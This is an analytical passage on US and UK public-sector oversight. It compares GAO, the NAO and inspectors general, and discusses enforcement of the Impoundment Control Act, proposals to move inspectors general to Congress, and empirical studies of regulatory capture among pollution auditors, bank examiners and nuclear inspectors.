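Congress has no committee that works through GAO's reports in the same way. Whether a report gets a hearing depends largely on the member who asked for the audit and the chair of the relevant committee. The agency head must tell Congress in writing within 180 days what the agency has done about each recommendation. GAO keeps the recommendations in a public database until the agency carries them out or they no longer matter, and sends agency heads separate letters about the most important ones.

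An IG cannot order an agency's managers to act on its recommendations. The recommendations go first to those managers, who are supposed to decide within six months how to respond to an audit's findings. If they do nothing, the IG lists the recommendation in its half-yearly report to Congress, with an estimate of the money the agency could have saved. Most IGs also add their open recommendations to the searchable database on Oversight.gov. An IG can raise the matter with the same managers again a week later, while GAO's auditors may not be able to because they have moved on to another agency.

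| | GAO | NAO | Inspectors general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations implemented | Usually between 70% and 80% after four years | 69% of those made in the six years to March 2025 | No single rate for all offices |
| Latest claimed financial benefit | $62.5 billion in fiscal year 2026 | £2.6 billion in 2025 | Tens of billions of dollars a year in "potential savings" |

These figures are a poor basis for ranking the offices because they measure different things. GAO waits four years before calculating its rate, while the NAO counts every recommendation from a six-year period, including some that departments had received only recently. Of the NAO's 1,716 recommendations, departments had implemented 1,178 and were still working on 401. If they finish all of those, the rate will rise to 92%. Any auditor can also raise its implementation rate by recommending things the department already planned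 to do.

The savings are even harder to compare. GAO and the NAO count benefits after someone has acted on their work. IGs count money that agencies could save if managers followed their advice, plus what investigators recover or courts order people to repay. GAO's $62.5 billion, announced in November 2026 as consistent with its five-year average, comes to about $69 for each dollar of its budget, while the NAO claims £24 for each pound. GAO has a far larger government in which to look for waste, so its auditors are not necessarily three times as good.

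One of the NAO's own examples shows how much judgement goes into such figures. The department responsible for the government's energy bill support schemes between 2022 and 2024 estimated that 0.7% of the money went on fraud or error. The rate for the earlier COVID-19 grants to businesses had been 4.6%. The NAO calculated what the energy schemes would have lost at a rate like that of the COVID-19 schemes and credited its advice with a benefit of £443 million. The advice may well have helped, but much of the energy support reached households as automatic discounts through their suppliers, which leave fewer openings for fraud than grants people must apply for. The NAO acknowledges that a precise like-for-like comparison is impossible.

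### Impoundment: a finding without an enforcer

Most GAO recommendations concern management, and an agency that ignores one has usually broken no law. GAO's findings on impoundment, by contrast, can identify violations of law. An impoundment occurs when the President or another executive official delays or withholds money that Congress has provided, through action or inaction. Congress passed the Impoundment Control Act in 1974, after President Nixon refused to spend large sums.

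The Act allows two kinds of impoundment, according to GAO's *Impoundment Control Act*. In a deferral, an agency withholds money temporarily, for instance because it has found a cheaper way to do the work, and must release it before the end of the fiscal year. In a rescission, the President asks Congress to cancel the money, and may do so for any reason. He may withhold it for 45 days of a congressional session while Congress considers the request, and must then release it unless Congress has passed a bill to cancel it. For either kind, he must send Congress a "special message". GAO reviews each message and also reports to Congress any undeclared impoundment it finds.

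By the summer of 2025, GAO had found that the Trump administration had unlawfully withheld money for infrastructure, libraries and museums, and Head Start, a childcare programme for poor families (MeriTalk, *GAO Flags ICA Violations, Remains Undecided on Lawsuits*). By November 2026, GAO had issued a dozen reports of violations, according to FedScoop.

GAO has not found an impoundment in every case, although Russell Vought, OMB's director, predicted in May 2025 that it would "call everything an impoundment". Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Latest Round of Impoundment Decisions Shows the Importance of the GAO* describes a case in which the Interior Department suspended payments for about a month. GAO found no violation, because the department had restarted the payments, had missed no deadline and had wide discretion over the programme.

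Vought had a better point when he called the findings "non-events with no consequence" and "rearview mirror stuff", in posts quoted by Talking Points Memo's *Republican Attacks On GAO Escalate After Office Condemns DOGE Cuts*. In October 2026 GAO concluded that the health department had unlawfully withheld $78 million for healthcare research the year before, Common Dreams' *Trump Illegally Withheld Lifesaving Health Research Funds* reports. The Act sets no penalty for officials who break it. Columbia Law School's *Appropriated, but Unobligated* notes that publicity sometimes persuades an agency to release the money. However, an administration that regards GAO as partisan may not be embarrassed by its findings.

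The Act does give the Comptroller General one means of enforcement, which is to sue in the federal district court in Washington with lawyers of his choice. The court can order any agency or official to make the money available. Before suing, he must send Congress a statement of the circumstances and wait 25 days of continuous session. Only one Comptroller General has ever used this power. According to Vance in *Congress May Have the Spending Power*, Elmer Staats sued in 1975 over money for subsidised housing, President Ford released it, and the court dismissed the case.

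GAO's power to sue became more important in 2025, when judges began to doubt whether anyone else could. In August, a federal appeals court ruled against groups trying to recover foreign aid funds. Roll Call's *Court limits funding lawsuits to GAO* (2025) describes the majority's view that only GAO can sue under the Act. The judges soon narrowed their opinion, but in September the Supreme Court's order in *Department of State v. AIDS Vaccine Advocacy Coalition* (2025) let the administration keep withholding $4 billion of the aid. The majority's provisional view was that the Act probably ruled out the groups' lawsuit. Raw Story's *GOP senator pushes back on pro-Trump Supreme Court ruling* reports that Senator Susan Collins, a Republican, responded that GAO should sue, since it had by then found seven violations.

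Dodaro told a House committee in February 2025 that he was prepared to go to court but had to be careful, because "when I go there, I want to win" (MeriTalk's *GAO May Take White House to Court Over Funding Freeze* (2025)). GAO had still not sued by mid-November 2026, according to Talking Points Memo's *Dems Warn Trump Is Trying To ‘Ram Through’ His Ally* (2026).

He had reason to be cautious. GAO's only lawsuit for access to records had failed for lack of standing, and the administration would surely raise standing again. It could also argue that forcing an agency to spend money is an executive act, and that under *Bowsher* an official whom Congress can remove may not perform executive acts. The Supreme Court has never decided whether GAO's power to sue is constitutional. If GAO lost on that question, future presidents would know that nobody could enforce the Act in court, whereas the power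 may still deter some of them if it is never used.

This argument gets weaker each time a president ignores a finding. A threat that GAO never carries out does not deter anyone for long, and the disputed money can lapse while the office waits for a safer case. David Super, a law professor at Georgetown University, told Talking Points Memo in December 2025 that GAO had "done so very little in this area". He also thought the office could have published its findings quickly enough to help the people already in court.

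Some impoundments leave GAO no time to sue. The President proposed the $810 million cancellation of September 2026 late on a Friday, and the money was due to expire the following Wednesday. This was a "pocket rescission", a request sent so late that the money expires before the 45 days are up. GAO objected only four days later, in its *Impoundment Control Act of 1974*, but the Comptroller General could not have sued for at least another 25 days. Courts can generally keep expired money available only if someone sues before the expiry date.

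The administration argues that the money lapses under the terms of the law that provided it, so the President has not repealed anything. GAO's lawyers compare pocket rescissions to the line-item veto, a power to cancel individual spending items, which the Supreme Court struck down in 1998. The Congressional Research Service's *Pocket Rescissions and the Impoundment Control Act* sets out both positions. GAO seems to have the better reading, since a 45-day limit on withholding would mean little if the President could avoid it by waiting until August. No court has finally settled the matter.

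The C&AG's nearest equivalent is his control over the release of money from the government's main account, which requires his approval. This lets him stop ministers from spending money that Parliament has not authorised, but he cannot make them spend money that it has.

One reform proposal would end GAO's role as enforcer of the Act and remove its power to sue, in order to reduce conflict with the executive. Debt Dispatch's *A Strong GAO is Essential to Fiscal Responsibility* objects that some conflict is inevitable if GAO is doing its job. Agencies might well cooperate more with GAO's ordinary audits if GAO could not sue them over money. But unless Congress let someone else sue, it would give up the Act's only enforcement power.

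Boston 25 News' *Watchdog says Trump can't cancel more than $800M in spending* reports that Representative Brendan Boyle, the senior Democrat on the House Budget Committee, has instead proposed requiring OMB to release money at least 90 days before it expires. This would give Congress and GAO time to respond to a late request. If OMB missed that deadline, though, someone would still have to sue, and after Eric Ueland's nomination, the decision whether to sue could fall to a former OMB official.

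## How the two work together, and the proposal to move inspectors general to Congress

GAO and the inspectors general (IGs) depend on each other. GAO writes the rules for IGs' audits, uses the results in its own work and sometimes audits the IGs. This arrangement depends on IGs being independent enough for outsiders to trust. Since IGs were dismissed in January 2025, some reformers have argued that they can't be that independent while they remain in the executive branch, and that Congress should take them over.

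### Who does what

GAO's *Inspectors General* (2020) explains that, under government auditing standards, an IG's office inside the agency it audits can count as independent if the law stops the agency from interfering with its audits and reports, gives the office control over its own staff, and requires the agency to explain to the legislature why it has removed the office's head.

Auditors must also look for threats to their own judgement. An IG who is an old friend of a senior manager has what the standards call a familiarity threat, and one who expects to lose the job over a critical report has an undue influence threat. Safeguards include withdrawing from the audit or asking another office to redo part of the work. If no safeguard is enough, the IG should abandon the audit unless a statute requires it, in which case the IG must complete it and disclose the problem in the report. An IG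 is unlikely to write in an audit report that fear of dismissal affected it, so these rules probably work better against conflicts of interest than against intimidation.

IGs and GAO share the audit of the government's accounts. At 24 large agencies, the IG is responsible for auditing the agency's financial statements, and most IGs hire private accounting firms to do some or all of the work. GAO audits the consolidated accounts of the whole government, relying largely on those agency audits. According to GAO's *Inspectors General* (2007), GAO and the IGs agreed on a common audit manual so that GAO could use the IGs' results.

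GAO also audits individual IG offices when members of Congress ask. In 2007 it criticised the State Department for repeatedly letting the department's own managers run the IG's office temporarily. Those managers might have had to audit colleagues they would soon rejoin.

### GAO's review of how inspectors general are overseen

Complaints about IGs and their senior staff go to the Integrity Committee of CIGIE, the IGs' council. The committee consists of several IGs and one official each from the FBI and the Office of Government Ethics. Four House Republicans asked GAO whether the committee followed its own rules, and GAO answered in *Inspectors General Integrity Committee* (2026), published in June.

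The committee received 16,245 complaints between October 2020 and March 2025. A programme manager sorted them and passed on 460. Lawyers then checked whether each case belonged with criminal prosecutors or with the Office of Special Counsel, which protects federal whistleblowers. The committee's members decided whether to close a case, ask for more information or have another IG's office investigate it. The committee completed 15 investigations in that time.

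GAO's auditors interviewed the committee's staff and examined a random sample of 79 of the 460 cases. They estimated that 24% of cases had met every deadline, with a margin of error of up to ten percentage points. They also studied five completed investigations closely. The law gives the committee 150 days to complete an investigation, after which it must update Congress every month. These five took between 427 and 1,246 days, and the committee missed 10 of the 73 required updates. Because GAO did not pick the five at random, they may not be typical of other investigations.

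The most worrying finding is that one person, the programme manager, could reject a complaint against an inspector general before it became a case. The committee's rules required a lawyer to check any complaint that the manager considered frivolous, but the committee's chair had dropped this check in January 2021 without changing the rules. GAO took its random sample only from complaints that had become cases, so its review cannot show how many good complaints the manager rejected.

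CIGIE agreed with all eight of GAO's recommendations, which included restoring the lawyer's check. A House Republican bill of July 2026, H.R. 9725, would go further, abolishing both CIGIE and its Integrity Committee and giving some of CIGIE's functions to OMB. Its supporters cited GAO's findings, according to *Inspector general group would be axed under new House GOP bill* (Newhouse, 2026). A House committee approved it before the August recess, but American Oversight's *A Bill to Abolish Watchdog Group Is Making Its Way Through Congress* (2026) reported in late September that the full House had not yet scheduled it.

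GAO's findings don't support this remedy. IGs may well be too slow or too lenient when they judge each other, but OMB works directly for the President, whose administration the IGs examine. Two former inspectors general, Roth and Dahl (2026), urged Congress to strengthen the existing council instead.

GAO left complaints about its own inspector general out of the review because it could not have judged them independently. The Comptroller General appoints that IG, much as the head of a small federal entity appoints its IG. If the Senate confirmed Eric Ueland as Comptroller General, he could choose the next person to investigate complaints about his own management. In one recent reporting period, the IG's office closed 18 investigations related to GAO, opened nine and processed 51 substantive hotline complaints, according to the GAO Office of Inspector General (2026).

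### What an outside auditor must check before relying on inside work

GAO could not possibly repeat every agency's audit, so it has to rely on other auditors for much of its evidence. Auditing standards in both the US and the UK allow this if the outside auditor first checks the inside work. The detailed rules vary with the type of audit, but the main questions are these:

1. **Are the inside auditors independent enough?** The outside auditor finds out who appoints them, who receives their reports and whether they have helped to run the programme they audited.
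2. **Are they competent?** Their qualifications and training are evidence of this, as are the results of earlier quality reviews.
3. **Is this particular piece of work good enough?** The outside auditor checks what it covered and when, reads the working papers and, where the risk justifies it, repeats some of the tests.

A good office can still do a bad audit, so the third question needs its own answer even when the answers to the first two are favourable. The outside auditor should also do more of the work itself when the work requires more judgement. It can safely rely on an internal auditor to check whether 40 invoices are signed, but it should be more directly involved in deciding whether a department will ever recover a doubtful loan.

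Without these checks, a mistake can pass from one auditor to the next. Suppose a firm working for an IG tests the access log of a payments database and doesn't notice that the log omits one group of users. The IG accepts the firm's result, and GAO accepts the IG's. A reader who sees that all three organisations agree will then trust the log more than they should.

If two auditors test the log separately, and each has a one in five chance of missing the gap, the chance that both miss it is one in 25. If the second auditor adopts the first one's result, it is still one in five. So the senators who treated the Treasury IG's audit of the payment systems as corroborating GAO's were right only to the extent that the two offices had gathered their evidence separately.

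The Integrity Committee relied on other offices' work with few checks. In the five investigations that GAO studied, the committee had no record of confirming that the investigators were independent, and 37 of the 90 monthly progress reports were missing. Its staff expected peer review, in which one IG's office examines the quality of another's work, to catch problems. Investigating offices were supposed to notify the committee if a peer review covered one of its cases, but the committee had never received such a notice. It also had no process for reading the results of peer reviews. It had never refused to pay an investigating office's costs, even when the request gave only a total.

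The committee also rejected some of the investigators' conclusions without explaining why. In one case, the investigators concluded that an official had probably abused his or her authority, but the committee found the allegation unproven. The committee published its report with the investigators' report attached, so whoever had to decide on discipline received two contradictory conclusions.

In the UK, the C&AG is responsible for the audit opinion on each department's accounts and cannot share that responsibility with the department's internal auditors. NAO staff use internal audit reports to identify risks, and may take some assurance from internal auditors' work where it overlaps with their own. International auditing standards allow an external auditor to use internal auditors as extra staff in some circumstances, but the UK version forbids it. So an internal auditor can warn the NAO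 about a weak payments system but cannot join the NAO team that tests it. This restriction makes sense because British internal auditors answer only to their department and lack even the protections of an IG.

The Public Accounts Commission, the group of MPs that considers the NAO's budget, appoints an outside firm to audit the NAO's accounts. The firm can also examine whether the NAO gives value for money, as the NAO does with departments.

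### The case for moving inspectors general to Congress

An outside auditor might hesitate over the first of those three questions when assessing some of today's IGs. CREW's *Letter in opposition to H.R. 9725* (2026), from a nonprofit that often opposes the Trump administration in court, counted 29 vacant IG posts in July 2026 and noted that several new IGs had previously worked in the administration. It also quotes the Defense Department's IG, who declined to investigate a matter because the Secretary had "indicated that he had decided not to pursue" it. An IG who defers to the Secretary in this way adds little to what Congress could get from the Secretary directly.

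Just Security set out the case for relocation in 2025. An essential part of an IG's job is to tell Congress how the executive branch carries out the law. This role closely resembles Congress's power to investigate, which the Supreme Court upheld in 1927 because legislators cannot make good laws without information. Congress moved the Treasury's auditors into its own branch in 1921 for much the same reason, and could now do the same with IGs. It could create a new agency to coordinate them or give that task to GAO.

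The Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* after the article appeared, and the decision strengthens the argument. If Congress wants to stop the President from dismissing IGs at will, moving them out of the executive branch may be the most reliable way.

Placing an oversight office in the legislative branch does not end presidential hostility toward it. In 1932 President Hoover tried to dismantle GAO by executive order. He failed, and a congressional committee concluded that interfering with GAO's work would defeat the purpose of the law that created the agency.

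### What the move would cost

Just Security accepts that IGs would give up real advantages. They would probably lose their direct access to agency systems and have to request records as GAO does. Congress could write a stronger right of access into the law, but OMB and other agencies have already shown that they can delay an auditor from another branch for a long time.

IGs would also lose their candid access to agency heads. The law now gives them direct access, so an IG can explain in private why a contract looks dangerous before anyone signs it. An agency head is likely to speak less freely to someone who works for Congress, especially when the other party controls it.

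The biggest loss would be in criminal investigation. Because of *Bowsher*, the IGs' criminal investigators would have to either give up their powers of arrest and search or stay in the executive branch. An IG's office that moved to Congress could still find a suspicious contract, but it would have to ask someone else to search the contractor's premises.

The IG's place in the agency also affects ordinary interviews, as the Supreme Court's decision in *NASA v. FLRA* (1999) illustrates. Unionised federal employees may have a union representative present when "a representative of the agency" questions them and they reasonably fear discipline. An investigator from NASA's IG office questioned an employee about alleged threats against colleagues and limited what the union representative could do. NASA argued that its IG's staff did not represent the agency because they were independent of management.

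The Court disagreed by five votes to four. The investigator worked for NASA, under an IG whom the head of NASA supervised, and was gathering information that the agency could use. The dissenting justices thought this supervision was too slight to make the IG's staff representatives of management. Both sides had some support in the Inspector General Act, which puts IGs inside the agency but limits what the agency's head can make them do.

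Congress wrote that Act and could change the relationship, as Just Security points out. But employees might then lose their right to a union representative, since a congressional investigator would not represent the agency. Agencies might also stop requiring staff to answer questions. Staff might then decline interviews, as some generals and officials did when GAO asked about Senator Tuberville's block on promotions.

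Appointment raises another constitutional problem. The Constitution bars Congress from appointing "officers of the United States", who exercise significant authority under federal law. No court has decided whether IGs are such officers, although one district court has held that members of the Integrity Committee are not. Congress would have a stronger claim to appoint IGs who only audit and report than IGs who also run criminal investigations. If Congress left the choice to the President to avoid this problem, he could still fill the posts with allies, who would then be harder to remove.

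The President could also veto the bill. A president who has just dismissed many IGs is unlikely to sign it, so the reform would probably have to wait for one willing to give up some power.

### Milder reforms

GAO has collected views on less drastic changes several times. In May 2006 it brought together a panel of serving and former IGs, federal managers, academics and congressional staff. GAO later compared their views with a bill then before Congress, which would have given IGs renewable seven-year terms and let the President or agency head remove them only for listed reasons. Most panellists opposed fixed terms, because an agency might need to remove a poor IG and because the change could disrupt existing relationships. They generally supported giving Congress notice and reasons before an IG was removed, but did not want further restrictions on removal.

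The panel's caution was understandable after decades in which presidents had mostly left IGs alone, but its preferred safeguard failed in January 2025. GAO's 2020 list of options went further and included removal only for cause, The Hill reported in *GAO provides guidance to lawmakers to protect watchdogs, prevent abuse*. Since *Slaughter*, that option looks doubtful. Fernando Laguarda, a law professor at American University, has argued that the litigation over Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook leaves room for protecting IGs, according to Government Executive. Courts would have to accept that IGs resemble central bank governors, and that comparison seems weak.

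Allison Lerner, a former IG of the National Science Foundation, suggested in September 2026 that Congress give CIGIE its own appropriation to replace the contributions it collects from IG offices. This would make its income steadier but would not have prevented the council's shutdown in October 2025. CREW reports that CIGIE already had more than $27 million in its account when OMB refused to release the money, and that the council stayed closed for 48 days. To prevent a repeat, a separate appropriation would need a rule that stopped OMB from withholding it.

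**Merging small offices.** Some IG offices are very small: in fiscal year 2006, the one at the Federal Labor Relations Authority, which handles disputes between federal agencies and unions, had one employee. An office of that size cannot audit much, and its IG may find it hard to criticise the person who appointed them. Merging it with a larger IG's office would give it access to specialists and some distance from the agency's managers.

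GAO's *Inspectors General* (2002) surveyed IGs about merging small IG offices into larger ones. IGs appointed by the President thought that mergers could improve the small offices' independence, quality and use of resources, including their ability to issue hard-hitting reports. Those appointed by agency heads expected no effect or a harmful one. Both groups had a stake in the outcome, because the first stood to gain staff and the second to lose their offices.

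GAO invited Congress to consider merging offices with related missions, and having the President appoint the IGs at the Postal Service, the National Science Foundation and the Federal Reserve Board. GAO's database marks both suggestions as implemented, based on a 2014 Senate subcommittee hearing for the first and a 2005 bill about the Postal Service alone for the second. The label is technically accurate because GAO had only asked Congress to consider the changes, but it doesn't mean that Congress made them.

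Mergers also look riskier now than they did in 2002. Moving a small office into a department would expose its staff to a hostile President, even though it would protect them from a hostile agency head.

### Which problems the move would solve

Moving inspectors general to Congress would protect them from dismissal by the President more fully than any of the milder reforms. It would also end a department head's power to halt a sensitive audit, and an IG's office with its own legislative branch appropriation would no longer need OMB to release its money. The objection that auditors cannot freely judge the people they work for would be much weaker.

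But IGs would then work for Congress, where a majority might cut their budgets or choose loyal people to lead them. They would still depend on the Justice Department to prosecute, and agencies could still ignore their recommendations. Their access to records would probably get worse. Moving IGs to Congress would make them more like GAO, so it makes most sense for work that already resembles GAO's, such as audits of large programmes, and least sense for criminal investigations and private warnings to managers.

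Congress could therefore move the auditors and leave the investigators where they are. This would avoid most of the trouble with *Bowsher*, but it would undo the 1970s decision to put audit and investigation under one person. An auditor who noticed a forged invoice would have to take it to another branch of government, and an investigator who kept finding the same kind of fraud could no longer ask a colleague to audit the programme.

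Congress could get some of the same benefit without moving the IGs. It could give GAO enough staff to keep resident teams at the agencies whose IGs Congress trusts least. Those teams would have less access than a good IG, but the President could not dismiss them.

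## What studies show about closeness between overseer and overseen

If GAO stationed auditors permanently at an agency, they would see more than visiting auditors do, but they might also begin to think like the people they were auditing. IG staff already face this risk, called capture, in which an overseer drifts towards the interests or outlook of those it oversees. Researchers have studied capture mostly outside government auditing, among inspectors of factories, banks and nuclear power plants.

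An overseer can be close to an organisation in three ways. The overseer can be physically present there, the organisation can choose and pay the overseer, or its leaders can have legal control, such as the power to dismiss the overseer or halt an inquiry. Studies often do not distinguish between these, although someone can work inside an organisation for years without depending on it for a job.

| | Where they work | Who chooses and pays them | Who can dismiss them |
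|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution auditor in Gujarat before reform | Elsewhere, with about three one-day visits a year | The factory | The factory, by hiring someone else |
| Examiner at a large US bank | Often inside the bank | The bank regulator | The bank regulator |
| Resident nuclear inspector | At the power plant | The nuclear regulator | The nuclear regulator |
| Inspector general | Inside the agency | The President or agency head chooses, Congress provides the money | The President or agency head |
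| Comptroller General | Outside the agency | The President and Senate choose, Congress provides the money | Congress |

### Factories that hired their own auditors

In 1996 a court in the Indian state of Gujarat ordered factories with high pollution potential to send the state's pollution regulator a yearly audit of their emissions. Each factory chose and paid a private audit firm. As safeguards, the court barred firms from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row and let the regulator withdraw the certificate of an auditor who filed false reports.

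*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that the regulator, the auditors and the factories all said the audits were unreliable despite these safeguards. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, though a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the sample, cost about 40,000. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

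The researchers and the regulator tested a different arrangement in 2009 and 2010 at 473 factories around Gujarat's two largest cities. They randomly selected about half of the factories and changed four things there:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor.
2. The auditor received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
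3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' measurements.
4. In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

The other factories kept hiring their own auditors. When the engineers repeated measurements at a sample of these factories, they found that auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they looked plausible and attracted little attention.

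Auditors working under the new arrangement were 80% less likely to report a false pass. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time, and they reported more honestly under the new one. So the improvement did not come simply from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

The factories also polluted 28% less, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the experimenters' research network. Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The regulator usually reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a factory's electricity, for factories far above the limit, so the others had less to fear from an honest report.

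Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they could not measure how much each one contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but no randomly chosen group received every change except the bonus. They also argue that the parts depend on one another. An auditor chosen by the factory would still want a reputation for leniency even if someone else paid, and one paid a generous fixed fee could invent the readings if no one checked them.

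The experiment therefore doesn't show that a central fund alone would make auditors honest. It does cast doubt on rotation as a complete remedy. Gujarat already limited how long an audit firm could stay with a factory, but the factory chose the replacement, so every firm had a reason to please future clients.

In 2015 Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state, with factories paying a fixed price. This suggests the arrangement is practical, though it may work less well over time. Duflo and colleagues warned that the engineers who checked the auditors might eventually collude with them.

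American banks also have some choice of overseer, because they can change regulators. *The Effects of Regulatory Office Closures on Bank Behavior* (Lim, Hagendorff and Armitage, 2024) reviews research on these switches, which has had mixed results. One economist found that banks performed better after switching. Another found that banks received better ratings from their new regulators but also failed more often, as one would expect if some banks were looking for leniency.

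### What happened when bank supervisors moved further away

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises nationally chartered banks, has its headquarters in Washington and more than 60 field offices. *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage* (Gopalan, Kalda and Manela, 2017) studied what happened to banks when the OCC closed the office that supervised them.

The researchers used the OCC's internal telephone directories to work out where its offices were between 1984 and 2014. The OCC tended to close a small office when a larger one nearby was losing business, so the closures were probably not a response to trouble at the small office's own banks. If the OCC had closed offices near failing banks, distance would have looked more dangerous than it was.

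The researchers compared the affected banks with others in the same metropolitan area at the same time. According to their summary in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Does Local Supervision Affect Banks' Risk Taking?* (2017), the affected banks' ratio of core capital (the owners' money that absorbs losses) to assets fell by 3.7% more. This is a modest change, equivalent to a ratio of 8% dropping to about 7.7%. The affected banks had chosen to pay more to shareholders, increasing dividends by 10% more than the comparison banks, and had not suffered larger losses.

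Bank failures also increased two to three years after an office closed. The increase was small, about one more failure per quarter for every 2,000 to 3,000 banks, and the statistical evidence for it was weaker than the evidence on capital. When the OCC opened an office, nearby banks increased their capital by a similar amount. State-chartered banks, which the OCC did not supervise, showed no change when an OCC office closed.

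It is less certain that distance itself caused the effect. If it did, banks whose supervisors faced a much longer drive should have changed the most. In their 2017 results, Gopalan and colleagues found this pattern clearly in only one size group of banks with their strictest controls. In the version published in 2021, they still concluded that nearness was part of the explanation, and added that the affected banks had also lent more.

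Lim and colleagues found stronger signs that distance matters. They studied office closures by all three federal bank regulators between 2002 and 2013, and compared small community banks in the same county that had different supervisors. Banks that lost their local office increased lending by 6% to 10%, mostly in riskier loans such as those on commercial property. They also set aside less money for bad loans, and set it aside later. The further away the new office was, the riskier the banks became. Banks that lost their local office before the 2008-09 financial crisis had more bad loans during it and were more likely to fail.

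Both groups of researchers considered whether local supervisors would be too friendly with bankers. Banks became riskier, not safer, when their supervisors moved away, so the benefits of being nearby seem to have outweighed any capture on average. Some local supervisors may still have been captured. Gopalan and colleagues found that banks with a longer relationship with the closed office reacted less to losing it, perhaps because that office had already become lenient with them, though other explanations are possible.

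Examiners travel to community banks and have no permanent desks there. Lim and colleagues therefore compared examiners based near a bank with those based farther away, so we can't conclude from their results whether an examiner should be stationed inside the bank.

Being local can also affect what an overseer wants. Lim and colleagues describe research by Agarwal and others on banks that federal and state examiners took turns inspecting. The state examiners were more lenient with the same bank under the same rules, apparently because they worried more about the local economy. A federal examiner working nearby might not share that worry, because a federal agency would still set the examiner's priorities.

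### A supervisory office that lost its staff

In 1983 the office that supervised savings and loan associations, or thrifts, in Arkansas, Texas and neighbouring states was ordered to move from Little Rock to Dallas. According to Bank Director's *When All the Examiners Left*, 37 of the 48 employees in the supervision department left their jobs rather than move. Only two field agents remained to watch almost 500 thrifts spread over 550,000 square miles.

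In *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, Kandrac and Schlusche (2021) compared these thrifts with others under the same regulations that still had a normal number of examiners. The thrifts with little supervision grew faster, made riskier loans and relied more on low-quality capital. They were more likely to fail, and their failures cost more, partly because supervisors took longer to close thrifts that were already insolvent.

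In 1986 the national regulator sent in 250 supervisors and examiners from other districts for six weeks. Kandrac and Schlusche reported in a 2017 working paper that the additional risk-taking then stopped. The visitors had no local knowledge or long relationship with the thrifts, so it seems that outsiders can restore some discipline quickly if enough of them arrive.

This case mainly concerns the number of supervisors, though people sometimes use it as evidence for keeping supervisors close. The move brought the office nearer to many Texas thrifts, but they still escaped proper supervision because almost nobody was left to visit them. It was also a single, extreme event. A regulator that loses nearly all its examiners cannot cope by dropping its least useful work, as one that loses a tenth of them might.

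### Examiners with desks inside the bank

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises several of the largest US banks, placed some of its staff in offices inside them. In 2009 it asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to examine what its supervisors should learn from the financial crisis. His confidential report later became public.

Beim found that supervisors had often deferred to the banks. Examiners stationed in a bank needed its staff to cooperate, and many thought that "a non-confrontational style" would help, according to his report, as quoted in Bloomberg News' *Plan to Stop Banks From Seducing Regulators Dies Under Trump*. This belief is understandable, since an examiner who argues with a bank's staff may still need them to explain a complicated loan portfolio the next day.

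But Beim found many of the causes in the New York Fed's own management. According to PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014), managers sought consensus and put findings through layers of vetting that weakened them, and examiners were afraid to contradict their superiors. CU Times' *Fed to Blame for 2008 Financial Crisis* (2014) reports that examiners felt demoralised when a bank complained about them and their managers gave them too little support. Some of Beim's interviewees also blamed a lack of seniority and training.

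Moving the examiners out of the bank would not have changed a culture in which managers softened the examiners' findings. Beim's report relies on interviews at one institution after a disaster, when everyone could see which warnings had mattered. He did not compare resident examiners with similar examiners who only visited, so his work can't show how much of the deference came from working inside the bank.

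The OCC also kept resident teams in large banks. In 2013 it invited current and former supervisors from Australia, Canada and Singapore, along with a former International Monetary Fund staff member, to review its work. Their report, *International Review of OCC's Supervision of Large and Midsize Institutions* (OCC, 2013), accepted that resident examiners had better access to a bank's managers and information systems. But it recommended moving them to shared OCC premises and rotating them regularly.

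The reviewers worried that examiners who stayed at the same bank for years could "get stale" and become too familiar with its middle managers. They also objected that an examiner who spends every day inside one bank rarely talks to examiners at other banks, and so may not notice that several banks are making the same mistake.

The OCC promised in *Summary of Responses to Peer Review Recommendations* (2014) to move large-bank examiners to a different large bank every five years in cities with more than one. At the time, about 130 of its 580 large-bank examiners worked in shared OCC offices, according to American Banker's *OCC Plans to Rotate Resident Examiners at Large Banks*. The OCC planned to reduce the number of people on site at each bank while keeping the same number assigned to it.

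The reviewers returned and judged in OCC (2016) that supervision of large and midsize banks had become more effective. However, they were assessing how well the OCC had followed their own advice, which is weaker evidence than a change in the banks' safety would be. The effort may also have been short-lived, since the Bloomberg News headline reported the end of a plan to keep bankers from winning over their regulators.

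### Nuclear inspectors who have to move

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began placing resident inspectors at nuclear power plants in 1978. These inspectors make the first assessment of an accident or malfunction, hear safety complaints from plant employees and sometimes inspect the plant at night or on weekends. They usually live in the surrounding community, where they may meet the plant's employees at a school or a shop.

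The NRC originally required inspectors to move at least every five years to keep them objective. In *NRC Needs Alternative to Mandatory Relocation for Maintaining Objectivity of Resident Inspectors* (1983), GAO thought that periodic moves did help inspectors stay objective, but it was concerned about the burden on them. The NRC expected inspectors to lose thousands of dollars each on average, and a move could be hard on their families.

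GAO recommended that the NRC encourage inspectors to move without requiring all of them to, and that it check their objectivity in other ways. A manager could consider, for example, whether a plant's poor safety record called for a fresh look or for someone who already understood its problems. An automatic rule would move the inspector on the same schedule in either case. But a manager with discretion may keep a popular inspector in place because the plant's operator has stopped complaining.

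The NRC revised its policy after GAO's report but still had a five-year rule in the 1990s. In NRC (1997), its staff wrote that the rule "appears to have contributed" to objectivity, and planned to try a seven-year limit to keep more experience at the plants. Seven years is still the maximum, according to the NRC's current description of the programme. The NRC also discourages inspectors from attending social activities involving plant employees and requires them to tell their managers about any earlier relationships with people who work at the plant.

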